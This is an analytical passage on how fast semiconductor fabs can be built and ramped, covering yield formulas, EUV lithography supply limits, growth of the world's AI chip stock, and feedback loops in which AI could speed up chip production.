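| Region | Permits and design | Construction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 6 to 13 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 to 15 months | 16 months | 23 months |
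| Europe | 10 to 18 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| United States | 14 to 20 months | 24 months | 38 months |

The totals assume that construction starts at the low end of the range for permits and design. In the United States, for example, site work starts in month 14 while some of the design continues until month 20. If the builders had to wait for every drawing and permit, each project would take six to eight months longer.

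These figures need some caution. Exyte's 19-month example was one recent fab in Taiwan, belonging to an American company that Exyte didn't name (TrendForce, 2025). Exyte also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* recommends building a digital model of each plant first, to find problems before they reach the site.

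VerWey's much larger sample covers 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Over the whole period, Taiwan averaged 654 days and the Americas 736, a much smaller gap than Exyte's. By the 2010s the gap had widened, with averages of 642 days in Taiwan and 918 in the United States. That US average covers only 22 projects, so a few slow ones could have raised it considerably.

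The two sets of figures are roughly consistent if Exyte's end when the building is ready and VerWey's end when production starts. VerWey's averages for the 2010s are about 21 months in Taiwan and 30 in the United States, six to eight months longer than Exyte's construction times. The difference would be the time spent installing machines and running the first wafers. With Exyte's minimum time for permits and design and Wei's one to two years for the ramp added, the total is roughly three and a half to four years in Taiwan and about five in the United States.

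### The building and its cost

Most of a fab's volume supports the cleanroom, where wafers are processed. Fans push filtered air down from the ceiling to carry particles away, and the floors above and below hold pumps, pipes and power supplies. According to Exyte figures published in Tom's Hardware, a typical large fab might have 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections for power, water, gases and chemicals. Many of these roughly 100,000 connections carry toxic or flammable substances.

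Construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, finishing in 24 months would take 7,500 to 10,000 people, and finishing in 13 months would take about 14,000 to 18,000. Taiwanese projects can use more workers because construction continues around the clock. Their crews have also built many fabs, so they can work from less detailed drawings.

Exyte estimates that a leading-edge fab costs over $20 billion, with $4 to $6 billion for the structure and most of the rest for machines. TSMC's projects suggest a similar figure. Its first plan for three fabs in Arizona came to $65 billion, or about $22 billion each, and The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that a fab TSMC is considering in Texas would cost $22.6 billion. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) gives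 a higher range of $25 to $35 billion for a 2 nm fab but cites no source.

Exyte claims that construction costs twice as much in the United States, but this raises the total cost of a fab by much less, because the machines cost about the same everywhere. If a fab needs $15 billion of machines, and its structure costs $5 billion in the United States and $2.5 billion in Taiwan, the American fab costs 14% more in total. Delay could easily matter more, since a company that finishes a year and a half later also sells its first chips a year and a half later.

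### From an empty cleanroom to full output

Chipmakers order machines long before there is a building to put them in. Delivering one EUV machine takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Once a machine arrives, technicians connect and align it, then process test wafers until its results match those of the same model in other fabs.

The fab can then send trial wafers through the whole manufacturing process. Engineers compare the results with the intended design, adjust the machines and try again. Customers also have to approve the chips. They test samples from the new fab, often for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at high temperature and voltage, to find parts that would fail early.

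Many of these stages can overlap. During construction, a company can hire operators and train them in an existing fab, and customers can design their chips. Builders often finish a large cleanroom in sections, so that one section starts producing while the next is still under construction.

Other stages have to happen in order. Precision machines can't go into a dusty room, and no wafer can be finished until the fab has at least one machine for every step. Trial wafers take 100 days, as long as any others, so engineers see the results of only three or four complete trials a year. They also run shorter trials of a few steps, but some faults appear only in a finished chip. The wait for results is probably one of the main reasons the ramp takes a year or two even when the machines work.

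The early part of a ramp produces very little. TSMC began high-volume production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025, but it reported that 2 nm made up only 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The 3 nm process, in production since late 2022, made up 30%.

A new process node adds several more years. TSMC plans "risk production" of its next node, A14, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In risk production, customers accept wafers before the process has passed all its tests. Wei says that developing such a node, building capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years in total.

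Wei made several of these comments when asked about competitors, including Elon Musk's planned Terafab, so he had reason to stress how hard the business is. But VerWey's averages, which come from hundreds of fabs owned by other companies, are only slightly shorter than Wei's figure of two to three years for construction.

### Yield

A fab's useful output depends on its yield as well as on how many wafers it starts. The simplest model assumes that defects land at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre. A die with area *A* then has *A* × *D* defects on average. Imagine dividing the die into *n* tiny squares, each with a chance of *AD*/*n* of containing a defect. The chance that they are all clean is (1 − *AD*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches the following as *n* grows:

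Y = e^(−A·D)

An H100's processor die covers about 8.1 cm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², enough for 87 such dies if they could fill the circle perfectly. The usual correction for rectangles that don't fit at the edge is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

With a diameter *d* of 30 cm, this gives about 63 dies. At 0.1 defects per cm², each die has 0.81 defects on average. The yield is e^(−0.81), or about 44%, so about 28 of the 63 dies have no defects.

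The manufacturer can sell many of the other 35, because an AI processor consists largely of identical blocks and Nvidia designs its chips with more of them than it needs. A complete H100 die has 144 of its main computing blocks, but the standard product uses only 132, so Nvidia can switch off up to 12 faulty ones. If defects in 60% of the die's area are harmless for this reason, only the other 40% has to be free of defects, and the yield of sellable dies rises to e^(−0.324), or 72%.

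The next table applies the same assumptions to several defect densities, with a small phone processor for comparison.

| Defects per cm² | Flawless 8.1 cm² dies per wafer | Sellable 8.1 cm² dies per wafer | Yield of a 1 cm² phone die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 33 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 28 | 46 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 42 | 54 | 95% |

Lower defect density raises output without any new machines. For large AI processors, cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 defects per square centimeter more than doubles the number of flawless dies and gives 38% more sellable ones. The number of working phone chips rises by only about 10%, because most of them already work. This is one reason chipmakers have often started a new node with phone chips and moved on to large AI processors once defect density had fallen.

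Wafer starts and yield usually rise together during a ramp, so the number of good chips grows faster than either. If a fab goes from 10,000 wafers a month at 0.2 defects per cm² to 30,000 at 0.1, its wafer starts triple and its output of good chips more than quadruples, from about 330,000 a month to 1.4 million.

The formula also helps interpret companies' yield claims. TSMC said in July 2026 that A14 had reached a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit test memory. Test memories are small, so a high yield on one doesn't mean the process is nearly ready for production. TSMC didn't give the area, but if it was 0.1 cm², a 90% yield means about one defect per cm². At that density, only about one H100-sized die in 5,000 would be flawless. TSMC has until 2028 to improve this, and a defect density ten times lower would raise the share of flawless dies to the 44% in the example.

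The formula usually underestimates the yield of large dies because real defects tend to cluster. Several defects on one die ruin only that die, so the same total number of defects leaves more dies untouched. A common version of the formula that allows for clustering is Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the yield in the H100 example is 51% instead of 44%. Neither formula covers faults that affect every die, such as a design error or a badly adjusted machine, which can account for much of the lost yield early in a ramp.

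### Six projects compared

The table compares a few real projects, using the companies' announcements and press reports. The costs cover different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Plant | Dates | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Announced 2020, construction from 2021, first machines December 2022, volume production late 2024 | $12 billion in the first plan |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Building complete by April 2026, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 | Part of a $65 billion plan for three fabs |
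| TSMC Tainan, latest 3 nm fab | Announced October 2026, volume production due in the first half of 2028 | Not announced separately |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek, first fab | Construction from May 2015, production from July 2017 | 15.6 trillion won at first |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first fab | Announced 2019, construction from early 2025, completion planned for 2027 | 9.4 trillion won, mainly for the building |
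| Micron New York, first fab | Announced October 2022, construction from January 2026, output expected around 2030 | Up to $100 billion for four fabs over 20 years or more |

Projects differ most in how long they take before construction begins. SK Hynix waited six years at Yongin while it bought land and negotiated with local governments over water and power. Micron waited more than three years in New York, partly because of a long environmental review. Samsung took only 26 months to turn a construction site at Pyeongtaek into a working memory fab, and the site had room for more. The P4 line Samsung is now adding there should be at least five times as large as TSMC's first Arizona fab, where TSMC planned to make only 20,000 wafers a month.

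TSMC's projects allow a better comparison because the same company ran them. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC announced its latest Tainan fab in October 2026 and expects production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. That is shorter than the two to three years Wei says it takes to build a fab. TSMC may have started preparing the land before the announcement, and it already has a large cluster of fabs in Tainan with water, power and suppliers in place.

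TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. Nearly two of those years came after the first machines arrived. In 2023, TSMC said it couldn't find enough people experienced in installing fab machines and that production would be delayed by up to a year. It sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

The second fab seems to be going much faster. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that TSMC was installing machines there in mid-October 2026 and would begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) said TSMC planned to start installation that month. If it did, this stage will take 9 to 12 months instead of two years.

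Hartware attributes the improvement to experience with American suppliers, regulations and project management. It also reports that setting up TSMC's overseas fabs used to take about six quarters and now takes four or five. Those figures probably cover only part of the work, since the same article puts the first Arizona fab at up to three years.

TSMC's second fab is due to start production about a year later than first planned, though the company describes it as ahead of schedule because it is measuring against a revised date. When TSMC announced the fab in 2022, it planned to begin production in 2026. It later postponed the start to 2028. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported that the company had moved the start up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner.

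### What makes a project fast

Experience seems to explain much of the difference between these projects. TSMC builds so many fabs that its contractors in Taiwan can go directly from one to the next. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), the company had nearly 20 fab projects under way worldwide in October 2026. The United States completed 22 fabs on new sites in the 2010s, down from 55 in the 1990s, so fewer American crews had recent practice.

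Governments can save time by preparing land in advance. Singapore offers chipmakers industrial estates with roads, electricity and, in some cases, finished buildings designed to limit vibration. Taiwan's investment authority helped Micron acquire land and coordinated the underground pipelines. Yet VerWey finds that fabs in Southeast Asia took 781 days on average, longer than in any other region, while Exyte ranks Singapore and Malaysia second fastest. Building in the region may have become faster since the period VerWey studied, or the regional average may include slower projects in other countries.

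Permits also affect a fab after it opens, because chipmakers keep changing their machines. An Intel plant in Oregon once got a flexible air-quality permit that allowed changes as long as total emissions stayed below a limit. Intel then made 150 to 200 changes without the separate reviews they would otherwise have needed, which saved hundreds of working days.

A fab needs suppliers nearby because it continuously consumes gases and chemicals that are difficult to ship or store. Several of TSMC's Taiwanese suppliers followed it to Arizona, where they had to build their own plants. One supplier of specialty gases told US officials that a factory would cost five to six times as much in Arizona as in Taiwan.

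Staffing a fab is difficult mainly because of the skills required, rather than the number of workers. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ 6,000 people directly, or about 2,000 each, far fewer than it takes to build a fab. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports that the company already had more than 3,500 employees there in December 2026, with one fab running and another nearly ready. Engineers who have never worked in a leading-edge fab have to learn the job in one that is already running, so TSMC sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for a year or more while its first Arizona fab was under construction.

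Starting a new fab with an established process also saves time. TSMC begins each new node in Taiwan, near its research staff, and takes it abroad later. Its first Arizona fab started with a process TSMC had used for years, and the company said the fab's yield was comparable to Taiwan's from the start of volume production. Fabs that start this way avoid much of the work of reducing defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm², but a country that hosts only such fabs gets each node a few years late.

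### Why fabs are large

The machines in a fab lose value whether or not they have wafers to process. Suppose a company writes off $15 billion of machines over five years, or $3 billion a year. If the fab starts 30,000 wafers a month, the machines cost about $8,300 per wafer. If it starts half as many, they cost about $16,700 per wafer. This is why chipmakers try to keep their fabs full day and night, and why TSMC cited higher capacity use as one reason its profit margin rose in early 2026.

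A small fab usually leaves more of its machine capacity idle than a large one, because it can't buy part of a machine. For example, suppose a process uses two kinds of machine, one that handles 10,000 wafers a month and one that handles 4,000. A fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month needs two of the first and five of the second, and keeps them all fully busy. A fab with a capacity of 5,000 needs one of the first, which is idle half the time, and two of the second, which are idle more than a third of the time. A real fab has dozens of kinds of machine with different speeds, so the waste at small scale is worse. A small fab may also have only one machine of a given kind, and if that machine breaks down, the whole fab stops.

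Larger volumes also help engineers find defects. A fault that affects one wafer in 5,000 will appear about six times a month in a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month, but only once in five months in a fab that starts 1,000. Engineers at the smaller fab will have much more trouble recognising a pattern. Experiments also take a smaller share of output at the larger fab, where 500 test wafers are less than 2% of a month's production, compared with half at the smaller one.

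Larger fabs don't seem to take much longer to build. In VerWey's data, fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 to 731 days on average, depending on the region, close to the 682-day average for fabs of all sizes. Larger projects probably attract more experienced builders and more government help, so size itself may still slow construction somewhat. But a company that has already spent years getting a site, permits and power connections has a strong reason to build as much capacity there as it can fill.

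TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown from a single $12 billion fab in 2020 to ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre for $265 billion. The company still expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first, and by 3 to 4 points later as they make up more of its output. Building more fabs in Arizona can reduce the cost disadvantage, but TSMC doesn't expect the disadvantage to disappear in the next several years.

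Adding to an existing fab is often faster than building a new one. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm machines in Tainan to 3 nm production, and plans to close two old fabs and use the space for newer processes. Converting machines avoids the wait for land and a building, but it reduces the 5 nm capacity used to make Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips.

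## How fast the world's stock of AI chips can grow

New chips add to the world's stock, and old ones leave it when they fail or when their owners stop running them. If *r* is the share of chips that leave each year:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − *r*) + new chips

If annual output stays constant and a fraction *r* of the stock leaves each year, the stock stops growing when it reaches output ÷ *r*, because as many chips then leave as arrive. If a fifth of the chips leave each year, the stock levels off at five years' output. It levels off at the same point if every chip works for exactly five years and then fails.

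Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, adding roughly 13 million that year. If production stayed at that rate, the stock would level off at about 67 million H100e, a little over three times its size at the end of 2025. If each AI copy needed a fixed amount of computing power, the number of copies would stop growing too. Further growth would require higher annual chip production, better chips, or software that fits more copies on each chip.

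While output is growing quickly, retiring old chips hardly reduces the total stock. If output grows 2.5-fold per year, this year's output is about 100 times that of five years ago, so retiring the five-year-old chips removes less than 1% of the stock. Chip lifespan matters much more once growth slows.

### If no new chips arrived

The table shows how much of the stock would still work if all production stopped, for example because of a war. The fixed-lifespan columns are based on output growing 2.5-fold per year until then.

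| Years without new chips | Chips last five years | Chips last three years | 20% fail each year | 5% fail each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 64% | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 85% | 0% | 51% | 86% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% | 41% | 81% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 77% |

If all chips last the same number of years, the stock shrinks slowly and then falls sharply, because fast growth leaves most of the chips about the same age.

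It's hard to say which column is closest, because operators publish little about how often their chips fail. The lifespans people quote are mostly accounting assumptions. In estimating the cost of an H100, Patel writes the chip off over five years and then treats it as dead. The investor Michael Burry has argued for three years or less. The argument for a short life depends on competition from new chips. Nvidia keeps releasing much faster ones for only somewhat more money, which could push the rent of an H100 from $2 an hour in 2024 to $0.70 in 2027. Old chips wouldn't face that competition if nobody were making new ones, so the argument isn't evidence about how long chips physically last.

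Rental contracts are better evidence of how long chips last. The two- to three-year deals for used H100s covered chips that were already two years old, so the AI companies that signed them presumably expect most of those chips to last at least four or five years. Owners also budget for spare parts and technicians. Without new production, they would eventually have to take parts from broken servers, but a reasonable guess is that most of the stock would still work after three years.

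The AI population might not shrink even while the stock of chips does. If the stock fell by 15% while engineers halved the hardware each copy needs, the remaining chips could run 70% more copies than the original stock could before.

### Where recent growth came from

Published growth rates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI has estimated that total computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold per year from 2022. In its analysis of inference, it estimated annual growth of 3.4-fold for computing capacity and 4.1-fold for memory bandwidth. The capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold per year.

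The stock's growth rate moves towards the growth rate of sales. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the 13 million H100e sold in 2025, the stock grows 2.7-fold, to about 53 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold again the next year, the stock grows 2.6-fold. Sales growth may be slowing further, though Epoch AI notes that the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

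Growth in sales has three possible sources:

new computing power = advanced wafers × AI's share of them × computing power per wafer

Growth in newly installed AI computing power from 2024 to 2025 seems to have come much more from using more wafers than from getting more computing power out of each one. The four largest chip designers' total spending on components, given in the earlier section on memory, rose from $22 billion to $52 billion. Logic made up 13 to 14% of the total, so spending on logic grew about 2.2-fold. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold over the same period. If wafer prices stayed the same, AI companies used 2.2 times as many wafers and got 1.2 times as much computing power from each. These numbers could easily be off, because the cost shares come from single quarters.

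The improvement looks larger when measured per chip, partly because newer chips often contain more silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, have two large dies where an H100 has one, so each uses more of a wafer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold per year. Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

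Memory bandwidth can grow faster because each new generation of HBM moves more data. Each stack for Rubin has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as earlier stacks, and moves about 2.5 TB per second. In the long run, though, whichever of computing speed and bandwidth grows more slowly will limit the number of copies.

It's less clear how much of the 2.2-fold increase in wafers came from a larger AI share. Epoch AI's figure of about 11% covers 2024 and 2025 together, so it doesn't show how the share changed between them. New fabs take years to build, so AI companies probably got many of their extra wafers by outbidding other buyers.

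AI chip production can't keep growing for much longer by taking a larger share of advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that AI used 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, so using all of it would multiply AI's wafers by about eight. If chips didn't improve and the total number of wafers stayed the same, that would support growth of 3.4-fold per year for only 1.7 years, or 2.5-fold per year for 2.3 years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports a projection of 688,000 wafers for AI processors that year. That would be about 18% of the world's advanced wafers, in which case AI's wafers could grow only 5.5-fold.

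More realistically, both the number of advanced wafers and the computing power per wafer would grow by 20% a year. To keep sales growing 2.5-fold a year, AI's share of those wafers would then have to grow 1.7-fold a year, reaching 100% in a little under four years, in 2029. After that, sales could grow only 1.4-fold a year. The slowdown would probably come sooner, because phones and ordinary servers also need advanced wafers. AI companies have already reached that point with HBM.

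### The machines behind the fabs

In his interview, Patel argues that ASML's EUV machines will become the main limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029.

He estimates that filling one gigawatt of data centre capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. Each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Another 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes roughly 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of new chips per year therefore needs about three and a half machines.

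The industry already has 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700. If all of them made only AI chips, they could produce enough for 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year. By comparison, the whole stock of 15 million H100e in early 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

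ASML's own plans are more ambitious than this forecast. ASML (2026) expects capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, plans to add 30% for 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028. That would be about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), so ASML could reach Patel's 2030 figure two years early. In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even this wouldn't fully meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to add more in 2028 (quoted in RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026)).

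The next table compares ASML's plans with AI demand. It assumes 275 machines at the start of 2026 and output of 110 a year from 2028. Its demand estimate starts from Patel's figure of about 20 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States in 2026. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which suggests about 28 gigawatts worldwide. The table assumes that demand then doubles every year, because the power needs of leading AI supercomputers have doubled each year while their computing power grew about 2.5-fold.

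| Year | EUV machines at year-end | Most AI capacity they could supply per year | AI capacity wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 340 | 97 GW | 28 GW |
| 2027 | 425 | 121 GW | 56 GW |
| 2028 | 535 | 153 GW | 112 GW |
| 2029 | 645 | 184 GW | 224 GW |
| 2030 | 755 | 216 GW | 448 GW |

AI would need nearly three quarters of all EUV capacity in 2028 and more than all of it in 2029. This roughly matches Patel's date and the estimate from wafer shares, though the table relies on Patel's figure of three and a half machines per gigawatt.

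That figure may be too high. OpenAI's data centres hold about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt, and at that ratio the 13 million H100e sold in 2025 would fill about 14 gigawatts. Epoch AI's 12% share then implies about 32,000 advanced wafers per gigawatt, about half of Patel's 61,000. Some of the difference may come from the other chips in a data centre, such as ordinary processors and networking chips, or from Rubin's design, which differs from that of the chips sold in 2025. If the lower wafer count also applied to Rubin, a gigawatt would need about two and a half machines.

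### Why ASML can't expand quickly

Money isn't the main obstacle to making AI chips faster. A gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs around $50 billion, while the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion. AI companies could pay several times as much for the machines without raising the total by much.

But the parts are very hard to make. A laser produces the light by hitting a falling droplet of tin three times. Up to 18 mirrors from the German company Zeiss then focus the light, and a small defect in their layered coatings can ruin the image. At 18 mirrors per machine, ASML needs about 1,200 mirrors in 2026 and 2,000 a year by 2028. Patel thinks Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people on this work, and new staff would need long training.

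Other parts of the machine move the wafer and the mask in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times the rate of gravity, and must align successive layers to within about three nanometres. ASML assembles and tests each machine, takes it apart for shipping and rebuilds it at the customer's fab, which takes many months. Its supply chain includes over ten thousand companies, and a shortage at one of them can hold up the rest.

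Suppliers also have reason to be cautious after earlier busts. Patel says each company in the chain plans for a bit less than its customer wants. If four companies in a row each planned for 80% of what their customer asked for, the last would build only 41% of the original request. This caution may be easing, since ASML now has orders for 2028 and customer interest for 2029 and 2030. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, so reaching 110 in 2028 would require shipments to grow 36% a year.

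But the number of EUV machines in use is also a stock, and it grows much more slowly than ASML's sales. Doubling ASML's 2030 output from 110 machines to 220 would raise the total in use that year by only 15%.

### Ways around the EUV limit

ASML rates its current standard machine at 230 wafers an hour, three times the speed in Patel's calculation. If every machine ran at that rate, the limit would be over 600 gigawatts a year instead of 200.

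Actual production suggests that the lower speed is closer to the real one. If the 1.4 million 3 nm wafers made in 2025 needed 20 EUV passes each and the other 2.4 million advanced wafers about 15, they needed around 64 million passes in total. If half to two thirds of some 250 machines worked on these wafers, each machine handled about 50 to 65 passes an hour. This is a crude check, because some machines were probably idle, developing new processes or making other chips, but it gives no reason to think that the real speed is near 230.

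ASML plans to introduce a 260-wafer model in early 2027, and it sells upgrades that speed up machines already in fabs. Patel leaves these improvements out of his estimate for simplicity. If the average machine became 10% faster each year from 2026 to 2030, the limit would rise by 46%. With demand doubling every year, that would delay the shortage by about half a year.

A newer type, High-NA EUV, prints finer patterns and can replace several passes with one. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel and Samsung plan to use it in production in 2028, but TSMC is waiting until 2030 or 2031. Since TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, High-NA probably won't help much before then. China may have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but Patel doubts that it will make many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production.

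Chipmakers could also go back to 7 nm, which they can make with older lithography machines and more steps instead of EUV. Patel's interviewer points out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 is only about three times slower than the B100 when both use the same number format. Patel replies that the real gap is much larger, because big models run on many chips and moving data between chips is slow. At 100 tokens per second for each user, he says, Blackwell chips do about 20 times as much work as Hopper chips on models such as DeepSeek's.

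This example is weaker than it sounds, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same family of manufacturing processes. The 20-fold gap therefore comes mostly from chip design and networking. Patel accepts that engineers could copy some of that in a new 7 nm chip. They couldn't copy all of it, and such chips would use more electricity for the same work, but 7 nm production could be a useful reserve if AI companies were desperate for computing power.

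Making memory without EUV would also save EUV capacity. Memory wafers account for nearly half of the 2 million passes in the calculation, and China's CXMT makes DDR5 without EUV machines, which export controls prevent it from buying. If EUV were no longer used for any of the memory in AI chips, a gigawatt would need only about two machines, and 700 machines could supply 350 gigawatts a year. But memory makers would probably get fewer gigabytes from each wafer, and memory is already scarce.

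Several of these methods together might double the limit. That would postpone the shortage by only one year if demand kept doubling annually.

### Electric power and money

Some people expect electricity to limit AI before chips do. If the industry produced enough AI chips each year to draw 200 gigawatts, and each chip lasted five years, the stock would level off at 1,000 gigawatts, about twice the average electricity use of the United States.

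Even the current expansion is difficult to supply with power and data centres. Patel says the United States struggled to raise the growth of its power supply from zero to 2% a year. Two percent is roughly 10 gigawatts, half the data centre capacity he expects the country to add in 2026. Companies are therefore buying their own generators, and Google has paid deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. Some cloud companies have also delivered less capacity than they promised because their data centres were late.

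Patel nevertheless expects power to be the easier problem. A data centre takes less than a year to build (Amazon has finished some in eight months), while a fab takes two to three years. A company that can't get a grid connection can generate electricity on site, but there is no substitute for an EUV machine in making the most advanced chips. So far, builders have kept up fairly well. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

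Prices suggest that chips were a tighter limit than power in 2026. Buyers who couldn't power the chips they already had would have had less reason to bid up the price of memory or ask ASML for more machines than it can make. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some buyers were ordering for later years. Power could become the tighter limit by 2029, when the 224 gigawatts of new capacity in the table would equal almost half of average US electricity use.

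The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review written for governments, says chip supply is unlikely to stop scaling before 2030. The EUV estimate is compatible with that, because it allows almost three more doublings of yearly output, followed by slower growth rather than a halt.

Limits on spending could slow growth before shortages of chips or power do. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the computing power added each year can grow about 2.2-fold annually. Three more years of 70% growth would raise AI capital spending from about $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output by Epoch AI's estimate, to about $4.9 trillion in 2029. Investors would probably fund that only if AI were already earning enormous revenues.

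If spending stayed at its 2026 level and chips kept improving by 30% a year, the world's stock of AI chips would still grow by about 80% in 2027 and 60% in 2028.

### From chip growth to population growth

The number of AI copies that the world can run depends on both the stock of hardware and the number of copies that fit on each unit of it:

population growth = hardware growth × efficiency growth

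If the stock of AI chips grows 2.7-fold in a year and engineers halve the computing power each copy needs, the number of copies that could run grows 5.4-fold, because the two factors multiply.

Efficiency growth is much harder to measure than hardware growth. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the task and the level. Some of that comes from cheaper hardware, which the formula already includes, and some may come from lower profit margins. Dividing the slowest rate, 9-fold, by 1.3 to remove the 30% yearly improvement in hardware leaves about 7-fold per year. This still measures prices, so it's only a rough guide to how many more copies fit on a chip.

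The table combines these rates. "Now" uses 2.7-fold annual hardware growth, and "after the wafer limit" uses the 1.4-fold growth that would remain once AI companies bought all advanced wafers.

| What stays the same from year to year | Efficiency growth | Population growth now | After the wafer limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model and its context length | 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| The level of ability | 7 | 19 | 10 |
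| Nothing, because each copy runs the newest model and needs twice the hardware | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Doubling the hardware per copy every year is an assumption, but developers do tend to use efficiency gains to build larger models and use more computation per answer. If they kept doing so after reaching the wafer limit, the world could run fewer copies of the newest model each year, even as the stock of chips kept growing. It could still run ten times as many copies at last year's level of ability.

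Hardware growth may be faster for AI agents than these figures suggest. Epoch AI found 4.6-fold yearly growth in the capacity to run agents, a figure that accounts for memory and communication between chips. With 4.6 as the hardware factor, the population of agents running an unchanged model would grow at the same rate. The efficiency factor would then have to exclude gains from better memory or networking, since the hardware factor already includes them.

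## Whether AI could run and expand chip production

AI systems can affect chip supply long before they can run a fab by themselves. If they help engineers design better chips or open a plant sooner, the added computing power can run more AI systems, which can then help with further improvements. How fast this happens depends on which part of the work they speed up.

### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson and other researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguish three such loops in the essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data that go into the next models. In the chip technology loop, AI systems design better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more fabs and the machines inside them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who recommended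 the essay in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, thinks people talk a lot about the software loop and too little about the hardware.

The table gives a rough time for one turn of each loop at today's speed, with people still doing most of the work.

| Loop | Time for one turn | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better software | Months, to train a new model | More copies, or better ones, on existing chips |
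| Better chip technology | Over a year for a chip design, five to seven years for a process node | More computing power per wafer |
| More chip production | Three to five years for a fab to reach full output | More wafers |

A developer that finishes a better model can run it on chips it already has. A better chip design improves only the chips that fabs make afterward. Expanding production takes longest because it requires new fabs.

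The production loop also has a lot of room to grow. Software improvements, which fit more copies of a model onto each chip, must eventually run out, and so must improvements in chip design. The number of chips can grow until energy or materials run short. Another Forethought essay, *The industrial explosion*, puts the solar energy reaching the Earth at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Five percent of that could power about a million times the chip stock of early 2026, which needed a little over 10 gigawatts. Any gains from the other two loops would multiply this. Nobody knows where the software limit is, though. If efficiency could keep growing at the 7-fold yearly rate estimated earlier, software alone would give a millionfold gain in about seven years.

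### AI in chip design and in fabs

The clearest evidence of AI helping to make chips comes from chip design. Engineers describe a chip's logic in code, called RTL, and then check that the code matches the specification. This checking, called verification, matters because a mistake that reaches the fab delays the chip by months.

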